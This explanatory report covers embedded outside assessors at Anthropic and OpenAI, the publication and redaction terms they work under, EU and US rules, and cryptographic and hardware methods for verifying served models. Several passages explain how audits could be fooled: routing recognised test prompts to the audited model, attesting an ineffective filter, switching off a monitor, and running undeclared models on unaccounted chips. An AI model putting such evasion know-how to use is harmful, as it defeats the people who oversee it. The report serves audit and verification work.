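On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. The six have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

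Excluding architecture could limit METR's findings on monitoring. If Anthropic adopted a looped network like GPT-6 Astra's, METR might notice that the chain of thought had become less informative without being able to find out why.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may describe those redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

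These are the best terms Anthropic offers. It is developing three tiers of access for assessors:

- In the first tier, assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute publicly.
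- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second tier. Only METR is in this tier.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Readers told that an outside organisation reviewed Anthropic's safety work need to know the assessor's tier, because the company's control over such reports ranges from a right of approval to no power to stop them.

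### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. Two cover Apollo Research's study of subversion and the review of alignment tests by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The third is with METR, which is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth is with Goodfire, which studies the internal computations of models and is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

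Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail, so they can be compared with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts |
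| Time | From October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended in early 2027 |
| Payment | Anthropic says its assessors should hold no equity in it and not depend on it financially | None, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
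| Redaction | Narrow categories defined beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap in what outsiders can check. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal-only model that engineers already use every day, the public report could not include that result. The complete findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee could act on them, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

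Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training encouraged and one on testing, internal use and detection. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

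Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. thezvi compares this to contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak basis for telling the public how safe they are.

### Following one awkward finding to publication

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that someone switched off a monitor for three weeks during a training run. Whether the public finds out depends on several terms in Apollo's agreement.

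The engineer first has to be able to tell Apollo. OpenAI keeps a list of staff the assessors may speak to. If someone not on the list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who fears trouble at work may decide not to contact Apollo. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

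If the conversation takes place, Apollo still cannot publish what it learned on the engineer's word alone. It must either verify the information independently, for example from the monitor's logs, or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI, which is a statement by the company that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

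This rule makes sense because the engineer may be wrong or may have misunderstood a planned test, and a false accusation in a public report would be hard to correct. An attestation also puts the company on record. But if only two people knew about the monitor, asking OpenAI to confirm the story could identify the engineer. Apollo can avoid this by searching the logs first, if it has access to them.

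Suppose the logs confirm the gap. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential details, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The report might then say that monitoring lapsed during training without giving the dates or naming the model. Readers would know about a serious failure but not whether it affected a product they use.

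Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. This right makes it harder for a company to quietly restrict a review and still use the assessor's name to endorse it, but it doesn't give readers the missing evidence.

### What happens when most of the evidence is redacted

METR's study of research at Anthropic shows that a heavily redacted report can still be useful. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure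 were 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers can follow and dispute the part of that estimate that rests on Anthropic's version of a public index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

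In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. The redactions make those conclusions harder to check, though METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

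Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He wrote that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but that publishing what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This defence is reasonable here, because almost any good evidence about how Anthropic speeds up its research would also help a rival. It would be much less convincing for a report on whether a monitor was running, since a competitor would gain little from the answer.

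The agreement for this study allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. McCandlish says the study is separate from the embedded assessments, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its narrower redaction rights under the October arrangement. METR's first reports under that arrangement will be better evidence.

METR disagreed with Anthropic even though the company had redaction rights. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

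### The fight over publication and Altman's pledge

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised assessors more freedom to publish than they first supported in negotiations. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks.

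Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that assessors it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by new assessors while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it redacts confidential information as standard practice.

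AI companies have some reason to worry about leaks. An assessor who learns one company's training methods might later work for another, and hackers can target assessors. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the assessors at work, which might prevent leaks but would also make it harder for staff to speak freely.

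OpenAI's November terms reopened the argument because Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September that independent assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. She believes only two of the four organisations can talk to employees at all. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, replied that the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson added that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

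OpenAI's terms do not meet Altman's pledge as he worded it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access, and Apollo is under restrictions on conversations that would be unusual for an employee. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still fulfil the pledge later. The current access may also be enough for some of the narrower questions. For example, an assessor without access to Slack can usefully review alignment tests, but would miss much of the evidence on whether staff ignored a warning.

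OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers before the announcement, which added to the distrust. All three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, and one, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two of the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, and he leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. The three now say that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week there he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

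Without the details, an outsider cannot judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI's dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. A company can reduce that effect by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss freely, and an assessor can ask to see that guidance.

### Money, independence and a small field

The simplest threat to an assessor's independence is that the company can stop paying its fee. To avoid this, METR refuses payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce does the same at OpenAI. METR can afford to because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

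Free computing also makes assessors dependent on AI companies, though to a lesser degree. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, and OpenAI will pay for the computing in Transluce's pilot. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of computing, an amount few non-profits could easily pay themselves. Assessors may have to abandon part of a study if the company provides less computing than they planned for. Agreeing the full budget before the work starts, and publishing it, would reduce that risk.

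An assessor can also have a financial conflict of interest without being paid a fee. thezvi relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

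The field is so small that the same organisations appear repeatedly. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI while reviewing a risk report for Anthropic. People also move between assessors and AI companies. Before Balesni worked at OpenAI, for example, he had written about safety cases with Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive. Such experience makes assessors more competent, but it also means many of them know the people whose work they are judging.

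One proposal in the negotiations was to bar assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If such a rule covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the company it left would have to find a replacement with comparable experience. Applying the rule only to individuals would protect secrets with less disruption.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model for a planned test by a British safety institute.

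### Duties to publish, to be assessed and to be audited

Laws on advanced AI can impose three duties on a company: to publish a description of its own controls, to be assessed by an outsider who tests the model or examines the company, and to be audited. An audit goes further than an assessment because an independent auditor has to check the company's claims. The table compares the main European, Californian and New York rules for developers of the most capable models.

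| | Must publish | Must accept outside assessment | Must hire an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | Yes, if the AI Office decides to evaluate the model | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where necessary | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | No | No |
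| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | No | No |

#### The EU

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but they may do the evaluation themselves. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

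The Act gives the strongest power of access to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. No assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI has a comparable power.

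The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the code on marking AI output, offers providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched early and cannot find qualified evaluators. There are so few qualified organisations that the second exception might apply more often than its drafters expected.

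The Code also calls for enough time for evaluations, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what may be adequate for most. SecureBio's four days with Astra would be a fifth of that. The fuller reports go to the AI Office, so a provider can comply while the public sees only a summary.

#### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess such risks and how well its controls work. With each new model, the company must publish the results of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by reporting that it used none.

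Besides requiring publication, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report serious dangers, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. If an assessor gets a company to make a public attestation, the ban on false statements could cover it, which would make it more valuable than an informal assurance.

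A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. By his account in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. An auditor who checked only that document might find full compliance while missing the systems that matter most.

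New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with AI assessors. In its original form, SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Companies would then have a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. It regulates audits that other laws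 require, so it would not itself require any company to commission one.

### The White House Accord, federal bills and a lawsuit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers outside checks but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This wording allows either, although an evaluator who runs a few capability tests does much less than an auditor who checks whether the company's controls work. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro.

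Under the Accord, a company could hire a friendly assessor, agree on a narrow scope and still claim to have kept its commitments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance services, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her question is fair. AB 1405 is one possible answer.

Proposed federal legislation could give an assessor's findings legal consequences. Anthropic shared a draft bill with a few congressional offices, and the text later leaked. thezvi describes the draft as a variation on another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, that is stronger than the Act in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient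 safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would have to support the request (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Under such a law, whoever chose the evaluator would strongly influence whether the government could act. The draft would also override some state rules. Cimino argued for common federal standards on publishing test results and reporting incidents, which are central to the laws in California and New York. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators, and that Anthropic would revise the text to make this clearer. thezvi objected that the draft would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing.

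In the week OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, but the state has yet to prove its allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages and records, whereas Transluce can only report the refusal when OpenAI turns down one of its requests.

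## Cryptographic and hardware methods of verification

Even an assessor with employee-like access usually has to assume that the model they tested is the one customers get. After the audit, a company could switch to a cheaper version under the same name, by mistake or to save money. Outsiders could compare the two models if the weights were published, but companies with closed-weight models won't do that. Other methods can check that the models match without revealing the weights. They range from a statistical test that costs under a dollar to mathematical proofs that take dozens of times as much computing as producing the answer.

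### Comparing two services by their answers

An auditor can save the answers a model gives during an audit. Months later, someone can send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers. Individual answers will differ because a model's output is partly random, so the comparison has to be statistical.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that uses about 25 prompts and ten answers to each from both services. A program takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. Call that count *k*. For services A and B, the program calculates

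D = (average *k* within A) + (average *k* within B) − 2 × (average *k* between A and B)

If both services run the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If the models differ, answers tend to match better within a service than between services, and D rises. To find out how large D gets by chance, the program can shuffle the answers between the services many times and recalculate D after each shuffle. It reports a difference if the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

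In simulations, the test detected changes such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected small losses of numerical precision much less often. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models as different from the published weights, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow" services that resell access to well-known models. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from the official versions. According to the paper, passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A provider that recognised the prompts could send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. The test is also poor at checking filters, because 250 answers are too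 few to catch rare refusals.

### Fixing a file with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of its weights before an audit without revealing the weights, and it then can't pass off different weights as the audited ones. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

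Hashing alone may not hide the contents of a small file. If the file contains only a filter's threshold, a number from 0 to 1 with two decimal places, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches the published hash. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and show that number only to the auditor.

A hash tree lets the developer reveal part of a large record. A program hashes each piece of the record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that a piece belongs to a record of a million pieces, the developer shows that piece and about 20 hashes. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed signing the final hash of such a tree, so that a developer could later reveal parts of its training record for checking.

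Hashing costs almost nothing, but it shows only that the developer had a particular file. It doesn't show that any server uses the file.

### Attestation by a protected processor

A protected processor, often called a trusted execution environment, can link a hash to a running program. It isolates the program and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with this key. A remote user can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hash with that of a program experts have examined.

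This attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a named program. It relies on the manufacturer to protect its keys and build chips without exploitable flaws, and on the experts to have understood the program.

The overhead of confidential computing depends on the chip and its software. On the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI data centres, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that it reduced tokens per second by 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 21.1% for one with 30 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead on the newer B200 of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

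### An audit that users can check for themselves

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype that combines hashes and attestation. The example in the table follows this design and adds a filter. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them.

| Step | What happens | Who must still be trusted |
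|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit | The developer publishes one hash of the weights and one of the filter, including its threshold | Whoever runs the public log, to show everyone the same entries |
| 2. Prepare | A protected machine starts an agreed testing program, and both sides check its attestation | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever reviewed the program |
| 3. Load | The developer sends the weights and filter in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the tests. The machine hashes everything and compares the developer's files with the log | The manufacturer again, because a broken chip could leak both sides' secrets |
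| 4. Test | The machine runs the tests and publishes a signed statement linking all the hashes to the result | The auditor, to have chosen good tests and a sound way of scoring them |
| 5. Serve | A second protected machine loads the weights and filter, and stops if either hash differs from the audited pair | Whoever reviewed the serving program, and the manufacturer of this machine |
| 6. Check | The user's software checks the attestation and the log, then sends an encrypted question. The answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit | Whoever wrote the user's software |

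Reviewing the serving program matters because the program could load the right filter but never send questions through it. The app that users check with also matters, since one supplied by the developer could display a green tick without checking anything. Independent software would remove that problem, but few people would install it.

This arrangement also deals with configuration drift. If an engineer raises the threshold, the filter's hash no longer matches the log and the machine will not serve the model as audited. But harmless updates have the same effect, so the developer would need to rerun the tests after each one, which is feasible if they run automatically.

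The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's protected processors without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype and $0.12 on the GPU. The same number of processor cores without protection cost $2.61, so protection roughly doubled the cost, while the lack of a GPU raised it about 22-fold. The overheads measured on newer chips suggest that a version with protected GPUs would be far cheaper.

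Schnabl and colleagues stored the model's weights at lower precision to fit it into memory. This compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on the GPU. Their design can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original. If customers use the original, somebody still has to judge whether the compressed model's test results apply to it.

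### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove mathematically that an answer came from the weights it committed to, without revealing anything else about them. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main parts of such a proof. The company commits to the model's weights and to the intermediate values it computes. A method called sumcheck covers the additions and multiplications, and lookup tables cover functions that are awkward to express that way.

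Sumcheck lets a company prove a total without the checker having to add up every term. Suppose the terms are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the company claims they add up to 17. The formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + 2*x* − *y* + 3*xy* gives these four terms when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The company adds *g*(*x*, 0) and *g*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 7*x*. The checker confirms that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 5 and 12, add up to 17. The checker then picks a random *x*, say 10, which gives 75.
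2. The company sends *g*(10, *y*), which is 23 + 29*y*. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 23 and 52, add up to 75. The checker picks a random *y*, say 4, which gives 139.
3. The company uses its commitment to prove that *g*(10, 4) really is 139.

If the company had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula gives the right value for at most one *x*. Real systems draw *x* from an enormous set of numbers, so they are extremely unlikely to pick that value. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

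Proving has become much faster since 2024, when zkLLM became the first system to handle language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table compares zkLLM with two systems from 2026. The systems ran on different chips, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
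| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion of them active for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, for example when a customer wants to check whether a hosting company is running the published version.

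FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it checks only one token per proof by default and doesn't check the random choice of words that most chatbots use. If a company cut an answer short, the proof would still be valid for the shorter answer. The vendor Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from a blog post that wasn't peer reviewed.

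These proofs require exact arithmetic. Models normally use rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds them. Sable proves the output of a whole-number version of the model. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 ranked the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard exams. The proof would apply to customers' answers only if the company served the whole-number version, and an auditor would have to test that version too.

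A valid proof can also accompany a harmful answer. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) ties each output to a published hash of the model's weights, but does not cover training or attacks on the model itself. If someone used a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon, the proof would correctly show that the model with those weights produced them.

### Checking a sample to save money

An auditor can check which model a company uses by demanding proofs for a random sample of its answers. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 5% to the company's total computation. If the company secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who demands proofs for 300 random answers has a 95% chance of picking at least one that came from the cheaper model. The company must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick,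 because otherwise it could use the right model for only the answers being checked.

Another way to reduce the computation is to prove only some of a model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models up to Llama-2-70B, though the result for the largest model comes from a single run. If the company swapped in a completely different model, every layer would be wrong, so any sampled layer could expose the swap. If it changed only one of 80 layers, checking eight at random would catch the change 10% of the time.

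*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that gives up part of the cryptographic guarantee for speed. The company commits to the model's internal values and reveals a few of them for checking. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The method assumes that different models produce internal values that a checker can tell apart. Experiments in the paper support this assumption, but someone might find a way to imitate the right values.

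Proofs can also cover the audit itself. In Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so it can't adjust the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token input, proving took 131 seconds and checking took under half a second. The proving time covers only the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

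### Replaying parts of a training run

A proven test score doesn't show what data the developer trained on. In principle, a company could prove every training step, but this is far too slow. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports that proving one step takes about a minute for a network with only 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 18,000 steps would take 12.5 days, and leading models are many thousands of times larger.

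Replaying a few parts of the run is cheaper. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a procedure:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number to make a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them.
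3. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the starting weights and the data order follow from it.
4. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts a sample of the text the model has just seen. Models predict recent training text unusually well, so invented checkpoints and skipped data stand out.
5. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results. Chips introduce small random differences, so the verifier allows a margin.

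The seed prevents a developer from writing a false data list afterwards. Changing one document on the list changes the seed and therefore the order of all the data, which then no longer matches the saved checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and divided its training into 18 stretches. The new checks, including the prediction test on 1% of the data, would add about 1.3% to the training computation, not counting the computation needed to repeat stretches.

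Repeating the training can detect text that the developer left off the list, which the prediction test can't do because the verifier doesn't have that text to test with. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one stretch, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, which showed which stretch to repeat. Without such a clue, a verifier who repeats three of the 18 stretches has a one-in-six chance of including the altered one.

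Small hidden data sources are therefore still a problem for checking data filters. In *Deep Ignorance*, 305 million tokens of biology papers were enough to undo much of the filtering. In a run of 550 billion tokens with 18 stretches, that many tokens would make up about 1% of one stretch, well below the 5% in the GPT-2 experiment. Saving checkpoints more often would make such an addition easier to spot.

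The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, so the developer must trust the verifier to keep both secret. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its data during training, so nobody can fix the data's order beforehand.

### Hardware flaws

Methods that use protected processors are only as reliable as the chips. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The next generation encrypts both, which matters because the largest models need many GPUs at once.

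Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of known attack on protected processors. Attackers can infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the running machine, or make the processor use the same piece of memory under two addresses. An attestation includes the chip's firmware version, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this doesn't protect them from flaws that only the attacker knows about.

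AI audits are a hard case for this technology. Customers usually use it to protect their data from a cloud provider that has little reason to attack them. An AI company under audit may own the machines meant to prevent it from cheating, and its engineers could spend months trying to break their security.

Running the audit on chips from two manufacturers would make cheating harder, because a company would have to break the security of both chips to fake matching results. But both kinds of chip would then hold the weights and test questions, so a flaw in either could leak them.

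### Undeclared computing

Hashes, attestations and proofs can show that a stated computation took place, but not that it was an effective safeguard. A company could publish a cryptographic commitment to a filter that catches nothing, have an auditor test it with ten easy questions, and give every user a valid attestation that this filter is running.

Attestations can't show that no other model exists. If a company attested only to what its public service runs, every attestation could be true while its engineers used a less restricted model on other machines.

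To find undeclared models, an auditor would have to account for all of the company's chips. Suppose the company owns 100,000 chips and its attested records cover the work of 93,000. The other 7,000 may be idle or broken, but in a year they could do as much computing as 70,000 chips do in five weeks, which might be enough to train a large model. The auditor would need to inspect them, or get the manufacturer to build in a tamper-proof record of how much work each chip does.

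Even that would miss chips the company rents elsewhere or buys through another firm. Sales records from manufacturers, bills from cloud providers and electricity use could help auditors find these chips, since the company doesn't control that evidence. Brundage and colleagues say the information auditors see should include how computing is allocated. Nobody has yet shown that an auditor can account for all of a leading company's computing, which is one reason the two highest assurance levels aren't yet achievable.
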